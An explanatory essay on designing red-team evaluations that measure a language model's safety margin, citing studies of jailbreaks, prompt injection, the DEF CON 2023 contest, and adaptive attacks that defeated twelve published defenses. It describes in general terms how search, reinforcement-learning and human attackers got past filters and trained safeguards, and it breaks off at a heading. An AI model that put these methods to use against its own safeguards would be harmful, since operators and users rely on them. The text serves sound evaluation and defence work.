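# How to design adversarial safety evaluations that measure a model's safety margin

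## What an adversarial safety evaluation is

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's knowledge or for the public record, to find out how it fails. Armies and computer security teams did this long before anyone did it to AI. AI companies now red-team their large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and often publish the results with a new model as part of the case that it is safe enough to use.

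An adversarial safety evaluation is red-teaming that tests a stated claim, for example that a person with no training cannot get usable weapons instructions out of a given chatbot in a weekend. Whether the results support the claim depends on the design of the test. Alarming outputs that experts collected over three months would neither confirm nor refute this claim, because they don't show what an untrained person could get in a weekend.

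### From war games to chatbots

Red stood for the enemy in war games before the term "red team" existed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the color to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the term to the US military, whose commanders assigned some of their own forces to play the enemy and probe the defense for weak points. The term later took on a broader meaning, and the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, a Pentagon advisory report of September 2003, counted devil's advocates as red teams too.

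Computer security adopted the idea with little change. An Air Force team published a vulnerability analysis of Multics, an early operating system, in 1974. Majumdar and colleagues date the first red teams at the National Security Agency to the 1980s, when independent evaluators played attackers against classified systems. In June 1997 the same agency played the enemy in an unannounced Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. The results of such exercises are usually hard to dispute, because it is clear whether the team got into the network.

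*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early report on AI misuse, recommended red-teaming for AI but still used the term in its security sense, in which experts plan and carry out attacks on an organization's systems and practices. With language models, red-teaming came to mean mostly writing prompts to make a model produce output it should not. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, adopts the broader definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That definition covers harmful capabilities and threats to infrastructure as well as harmful outputs.

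Jessica Ji, writing in 2023 for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, objected to the new usage because prompting a chatbot resembles stress-testing software more than breaking into it, and because the narrow meaning leaves out attacks such as stealing the model or poisoning its training data. To Majumdar and colleagues, red-teaming means questioning a plan from its conception, including whether to build the system at all, whereas AI companies mostly test what they have already built. Both objections about coverage are fair, but the narrower meaning also made measurement possible. Prompts take so little effort to run that a tester can try thousands and count the failures, which nobody could do with break-ins at a military base, though people then count whatever is easiest to run.

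### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. In some jailbreaks, the user rephrases the request in ordinary language or splits it into steps that each look harmless. Others come from a program that searches for text that makes the model comply. Many jailbreaks require no access to the model's inner workings, which is a large part of why they are popular. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. It matters more than a jailbreak that works only once, because someone with a dangerous project has many questions to ask and would otherwise need a new attack for each.

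In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or a message, and the agent follows them. A later CSET post surveying red-teaming tools gives the example of a company's AI assistant that can read and send email and access private files. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant mails the company's data back, even though nobody inside the company asked for anything improper.

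Developers set safeguards against both. A safeguard is any measure in a deployed system meant to prevent misuse, and a well-protected system has several: training that teaches the model to refuse, filters on what goes in and what comes out, monitoring of users' behavior, and bans on accounts that break the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the evidence on AI risk, describes this layering as "defence-in-depth": if one layer fails, another may still hold. The same report finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, though still at a relatively high rate. (A protective technique that researchers propose and test outside any deployed product is, in the terms used here, a defense.)

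Layers of safeguards complicate testing because an output filter may still block a jailbreak that works on the model. A tester with a special research account may also never face the bans that would set a real attacker back a day's work. So with any result, testers need to report whether they attacked the model alone, the model with its filters, or the whole service as the public can access it.

### The parts of a test

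A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have. CSET's tool survey illustrates this with a bank that hires people to break into its vault. If the bank fears cat burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the door, it gives them personnel files, since lockpicks would only make a smooth talker look suspicious. The threat model also determines what counts as failure. In another of the survey's examples, a chatbot gives false legal advice to ordinary users who trust it. Nobody is attacking the chatbot, so a test made up of crafted attacks could miss the danger.

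The attack, the judge and the metric fit together in a way that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put into compact notation. Start with a harmful request *P*. The attack is a transformation τ that turns *P* into a new prompt, τ(*P*). The system *L* returns a response, *R* = *L*(τ(*P*)). The judge *J* looks at the response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. With *n* harmful requests and one attempt at each, the attack success rate, or ASR, is the average of the judge's verdicts:

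ASR = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*L*(τ(*Pᵢ*)); *Pᵢ*)

The judge compares the response with *P*, the attacker's original request, rather than with τ(*P*), because an attack can disguise a request so thoroughly that the model answers a different, harmless question. Such an answer should not count as a successful attack.

A test set is static if the tester writes every τ(*P*) before seeing the system under test and never changes τ(*P*) in response to that system. In an adaptive attack, the tester studies how the particular defense works and responds, and revises τ accordingly.

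The judge may be a person, another model or a simple rule, and the choice affects the measured success rate. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated judges the same outputs from two models under the same attack. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's were 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Part of the spread arises because judges define success differently. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car and adds that the story is false. A rule that looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because it finds none, but a person who asks whether the text could plausibly hurt anyone may well count it as a failed one. Computer security rarely had this problem, because people could agree on whether an intruder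 had entered a network.

The last element is the attack budget, which is the number of attempts, hours, computing power or money the attacker may use. It is easy to overlook and can affect the result more than everything else. If an attack works one time in a hundred, an attacker with a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, but an attacker with a hundred independent attempts at the same goal has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A success rate is therefore almost meaningless without the budget. Some tests instead record the hours or dollars an attacker needed before the first success.

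### Discovery and measurement

People red-team for two purposes, which they often confuse. One is discovery, which aims to find examples of failure. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" because a single real failure shows that the system can fail, and the developer can then start working on it. Nobody needs to know how many attempts found no failure. A good discovery team follows hunches, drops unpromising lines of attack and concentrates on a weak spot as soon as it finds one.

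Measurement supports a claim about how often a system fails, or how much effort it takes to make it fail. Unsuccessful attempts matter as much as successful ones because testers need both to calculate a success rate. Testers have to set the goals, the judge and the budget in advance and keep to them. Habits that help a team discover failures will distort its measurements. For example, if testers spend most of their time in areas where they have already succeeded, the success rate reflects how they divided their time more than it reflects the system.

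With care, one project can both discover harmful outputs and measure how hard they are to elicit. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Anthropic, 2022) aimed to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs. Anthropic released 38,961 attacks for others to study, which helps with discovery. The paper also reported that models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to red-team as they grew larger, while the other types tested showed no such trend. This measurement is valid only to the extent that the attackers tried about equally hard against every model.

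This confusion does the most harm when a team finds no failures, because a discovery exercise that finds nothing looks much like a good score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against that reading because red teams frequently miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. CSET's survey, however, counts a vault that stays locked as evidence that the security works. Both can be right, because the strength of that evidence depends on the burglars' skill and effort. A professional crew's failure after a week of work is good evidence that the vault is secure, but a novice's failure after an hour is essentially no evidence. A clean result, meaning a test in which no failure was observed, can therefore support a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use) only when it comes with an account of who tested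 the system and how hard they tried.

### Two systems that pass the same test

A system can refuse every prompt in a test and still be easy to attack. Suppose a developer runs the same 100 fixed prompts against System A and System B. Both refuse every one, so both have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. The developer then hires a determined attacker, who reads the responses, changes approach and tries again. The attacker gets System A to comply in ten minutes but needs a hundred hours for System B.

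System B withstood six hundred times as much effort as System A, but the two looked identical on the 100 fixed prompts. Perhaps the prompts had been public for a year, and System A's developer had trained it to refuse those wordings and similar ones. System B might have refused them because its filters detect the underlying request however it is worded.

Running those prompts and publishing the zero would be red-teaming theater, that is, testing whose result would hardly differ between a safe system and an unsafe one. (The phrase echoes "security theater", a charge that the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) raises against the practice.) Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the idea an exact form. Let *q₁* be the probability that a procedure elicits harm from an unsafe system, and *q₀* the probability that it does so from a safe one. When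 a trial produces no failure, the odds that the system is unsafe change by the factor

(1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*)

If the two probabilities are equal, the factor is 1 and the result is uninformative. The 100 prompts had practically no chance against either system, so their factor is about 1. Kaur describes the opposite extreme, a procedure that succeeds nine times in ten against safe and unsafe models alike. This procedure is just as uninformative, though its high success rate would look impressive in a report. The argument uses only Bayes' rule, so it does not depend on findings about particular models.

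The developer could replace the prompts with ten hours of work by the determined attacker. To invent numbers again, this might break a system like A 95% of the time and a system like B 5% of the time. If the attacker fails, the odds that the developer has a system like A are multiplied by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, whereas ten thousand more of the earlier prompts would not have changed them.

The developer ultimately wants to know the safety margin, which is the gap between the attack effort a system withstands and the effort its threat model allows the attacker. If the threat model is a curious amateur with three hours, System B has 97 hours to spare and System A falls short by two hours and fifty minutes. If it is an organized group with 500 hours, both systems fall short, System B by 400 hours. Because the same system can be safe enough against one attacker and far too weak against another, the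 bare statement that a model "passed red-teaming" has little content.

Hours are a rough unit because one attacker may need a hundred hours to break a system that another breaks in thirty, so a single attempt can't give a reliable figure. If the testers stop at forty hours without success, they know only that the system withstood forty. The margin can also vanish once someone publishes a method, because the first attacker may spend a hundred hours finding a universal jailbreak that the next person copies in a minute. Still, systems differ enough to be worth measuring. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested leading models' safeguards on weapons and cyberattacks. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that some models resisted the families of widely accessible jailbreaks FAR.AI tried, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

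Tests that miss a gap like the one between Systems A and B tend to share a few weaknesses. The attacks may come from a narrow distribution, such as one family of tricks in one language, so a model can pass without facing any other kind of attack. The test set may be static, so the developer can prepare for it while real attackers keep revising their methods. Or the threat model may be unrealistic, with testers who have less skill, time or access than the attackers the developer has reason to fear.

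## Early industry exercises and the charge of security theater

Governments began to rely on red-teaming before there was an agreed definition of it. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 mentioned it eight times and directed federal agencies to write guidelines for it. According to Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, the European Union's AI Act followed in May 2024 with a requirement that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models disclose their adversarial testing. Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined whether the exercises that companies had published by then deserved this trust. Their study, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compares six of them and surveys the research literature.

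### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues found their six cases by searching for reports and news stories. Five were company tests of Bing Chat (Microsoft), GPT-4 (OpenAI), Gopher (DeepMind), and two generations of Claude (Anthropic). The sixth was a public contest in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. They warn that six published cases can't represent what companies do in private. They also searched scholarly databases for "red-teaming" and "jailbreak", followed up references, and sorted 104 papers by the risk studied and the method of attack. Finally, they read the public comments on red-teaming collected by NIST, the US standards agency.

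The six exercises shared no definition of red-teaming. Some teams did a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Anthropic's test of Claude 2 had a specific goal, risks to national security, but broad goals such as finding "harmful" behavior were more common. Developers hoped that a broad goal would lead testers to try many different things. But testers short of time sometimes kept returning to the areas where harmful output was easy to produce, and the more complex risks may have gone untested.

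Teams also differed in what they attacked. Most testers reached the model through an API, the interface that lets outside software send it prompts. Some experts received versions without safeguards, and teams that used language models as attackers usually needed full access to the target's parameters. In comments to NIST, several respondents, including OpenAI and Mozilla, asked for a distinction between testing a model and testing the whole system built around it.

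The clearest evidence on what should count as a successful attack comes from the papers. Feffer and colleagues separate "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what is harmful, from "consentive" ones, where everybody agrees. Their main example of a dissentive risk is hate speech, while leaking private information is a consentive one. Of the 104 papers, 69 studied only dissentive risks and 19 only consentive ones. Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers spend too much effort on output that may be acceptable in context. Dissentive risks can still be serious, though. They include bomb-making questions, because some people may find an answer admissible in some contexts.

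The testers' resources were just as uneven. Crowdworkers and contest entrants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task, whereas two of the exercises, including GPT-4's, lasted six or seven months before release. Reports often included crowdworkers' hourly pay but omitted the cost of experts, and none gave the total cost. A reader therefore can't infer much about the attack budget from "experts tested the model for six months", which could mean three people working one day a week or fifty working full time.

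Three of the six teams published examples of the harmful behavior they found. Only Anthropic's 2022 project released its whole set of attacks, while OpenAI published some examples for GPT-4 and withheld the rest. Developers have reason to be cautious, because published attacks can help future attackers. But Feffer and colleagues point out that this concern hardly applies to disclosing costs, and they want reports to name the significant risks that a team knowingly left unaddressed.

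All six exercises found problematic behavior, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers proposed fixes, but often described them so generally that outsiders couldn't tell whether they had worked. Outside researchers who reported jailbreaks also rarely saw clear fixes. OpenAI did change ChatGPT after a team got it to reveal training data, but only once the team's paper was out, 90 days after the team first told the company.

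### The question bank, tried on DEF CON

As a remedy, Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions for red teams. Before the exercise, a team should say which version of the model it will attack, with which safeguards in place, under what threat model, and why the vulnerability it is targeting matters more than others. It should also state how much risk is acceptable and what will count as success. The questions for the exercise itself cover who the testers are, what motivates them, what instructions, tools and access they have, and whether their resources match a real adversary's. Afterwards, the team should report what the work cost, whether it met its own criteria, who will see the findings, who has to fix the problems, and how anyone will check the fixes.

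The paper presents the bank as a starting point. Its best questions concern acceptable risk and realistic resources, because a team that answers both has most of what it needs to state a safety margin. The others mostly make a test easier to understand. A developer could answer nearly all of them about the 100 fixed prompts that Systems A and B both passed without making those prompts a better test.

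DEF CON shows what the questions can bring out. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people attacked models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on a platform built by the company Scale AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The White House supported the event, and one of its science officials, Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, presented it as the first public assessment of its kind. Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, a news summary. (Feffer and colleagues write that testers at live events could complete only one task, but that can't be right for DEF CON, where the three winners made 21, 24 and 27 submissions.)

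*Generative Red Team Challenge*, a slide deck of initial data, lists the contestants' tasks, which included extracting a hidden credit card number, making the model get a sum wrong, and making it claim to be a licensed therapist. Each task corresponded to a principle in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The organizers therefore had a list of values to test but no single threat model, and the same contestant could act as a thief in one conversation and a student doing arithmetic in the next.

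Contestants also spread their attempts unevenly, with six of the 21 tasks drawing half of the 17,469 conversations. The credit card task drew 2,350, while a task about models that overcorrect for bias drew 191. These totals mostly reflect which tasks people chose to try, so they don't show whether models are worse at protecting card numbers than at avoiding overcorrection.

A success rate is even harder to extract. When contestants believed they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading, and graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. (The deck gives 45.39%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The success rate is 15% if the 2,702 successes are divided by all conversations, and about 3% if they are divided by the prompts contestants typed, which were roughly half of the 164,208 messages. None of these is an attack success rate as defined earlier, because nobody fixed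 the goals and the number of attempts beforehand.

The organizers later released many of the conversations and a transparency report. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the report's summary. Some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training, and others systems with extra safety layers. CyberScoop reported that the event had exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of the models on the market, but the released conversations carry no vendor labels, so readers can't tell from them which vendors' products had those gaps. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* noted that the report is not presented as settling how common the failures are.

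DEF CON did show that strangers with less than an hour each could make the chatbots of 2023 fail in many different ways. The most successful strategies looked like ordinary use, which few people would have thought to put in a test plan. Participants asked for a story, set up a role, or spoke with authority on a subject until the model agreed. The organizers concluded that users who mention their own opinions could unintentionally steer a model into a false answer.

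### Whether the charge holds

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, popularized the phrase "security theater" after the September 11, 2001 attacks to describe airport checks that make passengers feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer and colleagues apply it more narrowly than their subtitle suggests. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they criticize the habit of offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk, which they think does more to calm regulators than to solve anything.

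Their most striking piece of evidence is that none of the six exercises stopped a release. I think it is weaker than it looks.

The cases came from public reports, and companies seldom publish a report on a model they never release, so the sample would look the same if red-teaming had stopped the release of several models.

The poor record of follow-up matters more. Companies may well have fixed problems without saying so, but a regulator who has only the published record can't tell a private fix from no fix. A statement that a company has red-teamed its model then reassures people without giving them anything to check, which is close to what Schneier meant by security theater.

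On the other side, Feffer and colleagues report that every exercise revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which a purely theatrical exercise wouldn't do. But if red teams find failures in all six of the systems they test, the fact that they found some can't show which system is safest. This is Kaur's case of a procedure that succeeds against nearly everything. The details of the failures help the engineers who have to repair them, but knowing only that red teams found failures is of almost no use to a regulator.

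The charge of security theater is therefore fair when a company offers "we red-teamed it" as proof of safety, but the evidence doesn't support extending the charge to the exercises themselves.

### What the critics would test instead

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) blame researchers' priorities. Writing for Scale AI, which provided the DEF CON platform, they want testers to start from a product's written safety specification instead of abstract ethical principles, so that testers know what counts as a breach. An assistant for novelists may need to write violent scenes that a math tutor for children should refuse. The arithmetic errors found at DEF CON would be serious in the tutor but trivial in the novelist's assistant.

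Wang and colleagues also want threat models that resemble real attackers, which would restrict the attacker more in some tests and less in others. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot can't send unlimited prompts with obvious intent, because the company can ban the account or patch the flaw. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can usually train the safeguards away in a few steps, so a test that limits this attacker to prompts overstates the model's safety. For chatbots, Wang and colleagues would prioritize testing long conversations over single messages, since models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several turns.

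Their last demand is to test the whole system, including the monitoring and the bans. They also recommend testing each safeguard alone as well as in combination. If a model's own refusals and an external filter catch and miss the same requests, the second layer adds nothing, and a test of the whole system would not reveal this.

The proposal's weak point is that the company writes the specification. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may profit from a product that is addictive and unhealthy for some users. If the specification doesn't mention addiction, such a product can pass every test against it.

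Sociotechnical critics, who study technology together with the people and institutions around it, start from this problem. Singh and colleagues, working for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They object that the public can probe systems only after companies have built them, and has no say in what the companies build or what counts as harm. One interviewee, who works on responsible AI, said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." The DEF CON finding about innocent users supports him, since those conversations would count as background in a test made up of hostile attackers.

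Majumdar and colleagues propose red-teaming at seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. They also want organizations to track every finding until someone has verified the fix, and they call red-teaming without such tracking "performative". Two of the three authors belong to the same Alliance that co-produced the Data & Society report, so the two critiques are not fully independent. Verifying fixes would address the worst failing in Feffer's six cases and require little of companies. The wider seven-stage review is harder to turn into evidence, because two competent teams could question the same plan and reach opposite conclusions, and there would be no count of attempts to settle the disagreement.

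*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether researchers think about these issues, using interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty of them treated red-teaming as a search through the space of possible prompts for as many successful attacks as possible. Nineteen worked only on single messages, and none had collaborated on red-teaming with experts outside computer science.

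The interviews also show how harm comes to be defined in a static test set. Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets, including the harm categories other people had chosen. One kept mostly requests about illegal acts because fake celebrity news seemed less serious to him. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with the labels. A third found that a dataset listing more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same few in different words. Each choice is defensible, but each changes the success rate reported in later papers, and readers of those papers will rarely learn about it.

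Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, one was in high school, and only three came from industry, although the researchers had invited sixteen industry practitioners. The study is therefore good evidence about public datasets but weak evidence about red teaming at OpenAI or Google.

### The reply from discovery

Practitioners answer much of this criticism by saying that red-teaming was meant to find problems and that critics are grading it as if it were an exam. Microsoft, for example, set up an AI red team in 2018 to think like attackers and probe AI systems for failures, and the team's remit later grew to include offensive and false output as well as security flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's experience as lessons, as one would expect from a discovery exercise. Engineers can learn from the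 failures of a hundred products with different uses without giving the products a common score.

On this view, some of the disorder that Feffer and colleagues describe is healthy. They partly agree, noting that vague instructions keep testers from looking only where the organizers expect trouble, but also make the findings less likely to matter in real use. Singh and colleagues go further and argue that standardization would threaten the freedom from the institution's own procedures that makes military red teams valuable. That freedom lets testers adapt their attacks as they go and look for dangerous flaws that a checklist might miss.

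The reply is right about how to run a search for flaws, but it doesn't justify a company citing the search afterwards as a measurement. OpenAI can reasonably say what its experts found in GPT-4 and what it changed. To claim that GPT-4 would withstand a particular kind of attacker, OpenAI would need a second exercise designed to test that claim.

The organizers of the DEF CON contest moved some way in this direction a year later. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that in August 2024, 495 hackers tested a single open model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the event as less flashy and more procedural than its predecessor, with less interest in one-off prompts. To earn a cash bounty, participants had to show that the public needed a clearer account of the model's purpose, capacities or hazards. They could still search wherever they liked,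 but now they could test the model against its published documentation. However, the judges included representatives of OLMo's safety program, who were therefore judging whether their own description of the model was good enough.

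## Twelve defenses retested by attackers who adapt

A product specification can define what counts as a breach, but not how hard testers should try to cause one. Researchers who work on image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, argued about this years before chatbots became popular. They learned much of what they know by breaking one another's defenses.

### The precedent in image classifiers

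An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, although the classifier now gets it wrong. To make one, an attacker starts from an image *x* with the true label *y* and looks for a nearby image *x′* that makes the classifier's error *L* as large as possible:

maximize *L*(*x′*, *y*) subject to ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. A common choice is 0.031, which lets the attacker shift each pixel by about 3% of its full range. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the error. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and repeats, sometimes thousands of times.

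Many early defenses worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The inventors of all nine claimed that their defenses withstood an attacker with full access. Seven appeared strong because they scrambled the gradient. An attacker could no longer follow it to misclassified images, but those images still existed and could be found in other ways. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each defense's inventors had set.

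One of the seven resized and padded every image at random before classifying it. Its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack, which takes many of the random choices into account, as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another defense combined re-encoded pixels with adversarial training, in which developers keep generating adversarial examples against a model and training it on them. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training alone achieved under attack. Adversarial training alone was one of the two defenses whose claims held up.

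Athalye and colleagues have the adaptive attacker start once the defense is complete, and the attacker may use any method the threat model allows. If the defenders then change the defense, the attacker gets another turn. This order matters because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a single successful attack is enough to disprove that.

The field took the advice, at least on paper, and by 2020 nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defenses they picked from the top conferences, though they did not always reduce accuracy to zero. The inventors of twelve defenses confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

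Often the inventors had reused, unchanged, an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense. Others had designed a new attack that was flawed. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected one defense to survive because its inventors seemed to have done everything right. It used a separate detector for each class of image. The inventors' attack tried to fool many detectors at once, but a real attacker has to fool only the detector for the predicted class. Correcting this flaw reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%.

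Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a scrambled gradient, such as random guessing that finds failures a guided search misses, and warned that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers turned even this advice into a fixed test and began to treat a defense with none of the signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defense can pass all five checks and still depend on a scrambled gradient.

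Image classifiers remain hard to protect. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains effective in adaptive tests, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't generalize to other threat models. Some newer defenses have mathematical guarantees, but these typically cover only the smallest of the changes a person wouldn't notice.

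### Four kinds of attacker and one loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) retested twelve defenses for language models in the same way. The team included Carlini, who had worked on both earlier studies, Tramèr, who had led the second, and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They considered tests of language model defenses less advanced than tests in image research had been a decade earlier. Researchers mostly reused a fixed set of old jailbreaks or prompt injections, or ran a generic attack program on a small budget without fitting it to the defense.

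The team chose twelve defenses from four families. Prompting defenses add protective instructions to the prompt. Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filters are separate models that screen inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defenses run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Attackers could have one of three levels of access. With white-box access, they see everything, including the model's parameters and gradients. At the middle level, they can only send queries, but they get back the model's numerical scores along with its answer. At the lowest level, they see only the answer, as a customer would.

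Every attack in the study runs the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate inputs, scores how close each came to succeeding, selects the most promising, and updates the way of proposing the next batch. Four kinds of attacker ran it:

- Gradient attacks carry over the method from images. They work less reliably on text, because nobody can change a word by 3%, and the team used them against only one defense.
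- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack. The attacking model had five rounds per session to revise its attempt and 32 sessions per goal, and its training rewarded whatever had worked. It also received the methods section of the paper that described the defense.
- Search keeps a pool of attempts and has a language model write variations on some of them, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario.
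- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defense with the attack they thought most likely to work. They used the search attack on eight of the twelve, and human contestants also attacked most of those eight. They used reinforcement learning on the other four. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, which was justified because in one case the attacking model had learned to earn a high score in a way that had nothing to do with the defense.

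### Results by family

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, a post on his software blog, spells out the values in the study's main chart:

| Family | Defense | Success of static or weak attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 0% | 99% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 8% | 100% |
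| Training | StruQ | 62% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 0% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | 0% | 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

Nine of the twelve success rates for adaptive attacks are 90% or higher. Several values in the static column match Nasr and colleagues' own runs of one stock injection against Gemini-2.5 Pro, a Google model, rather than the results the defenses' inventors published. The published figures tended to be lower, and the team writes that most of the twelve defenses were originally published with claimed attack success rates near zero. For Model Armor, a Google product, the chart shows 0% but the detailed results show 28%. The defenses were also tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be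 used to rank them.

Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On a model whose developers had trained it to resist injections, the stock injection succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 4% against Prompt Sandwiching, but the search attack succeeded 99% of the time against both. On Gemini-2.5 Pro with no defense, the stock injection succeeded 30% of the time and the search attack every time, so neither prompting defense did much to stop the search attack. The third prompting defense, RPO, automatically tunes a protective prompt against known jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning got past it in 98% of cases according to the paper's text (99% in its chart), and the gradient attack did so in 96%.

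The training defenses did no better. Static attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted injections, and the search raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets injections, both failed every time. Nasr and colleagues think this repeats the image results, where training on ready-made attacks gave no lasting protection and only training against newly optimized attacks helped.

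The search used the filter's confidence score as feedback and succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters. PIGuard resisted best, with the search succeeding 71% of the time, but it also blocked legitimate work. Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defense and 39% with PIGuard, a loss of nearly half. A filter that blocks this much legitimate work will stop some attacks too, and we don't know whether PIGuard would still resist at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

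Data Sentinel and MELON are the secret-knowledge defenses. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspicious text, on the theory that a hidden instruction would distract it. This defense had reportedly missed almost nothing in earlier tests. Attackers using reinforcement learning still got the protected model to do their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since only the untrusted text could then have prompted them. The search succeeded against MELON 89% of the time on Gemini-2.5 Pro.

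GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, resisted the search better than the other models did. The search succeeded against it between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would close this gap, but they didn't test it. They also conclude that the prompting defenses add nothing to an undefended model. Their GPT-5 Mini results don't quite support this, since the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and 47% with Spotlighting. The search varies a good deal from run to run, so chance may explain part of that 28-point drop, but probably not all of it.

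In the most quoted comparison, human contestants and the search attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The 31-point gap is not a fair measure of people against machines, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search had a single run with no restart. Among the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest does establish that every combination of model and defense in those scenarios had a vulnerability, and that a tester who relied on the search alone would have missed about nine of them.

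### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

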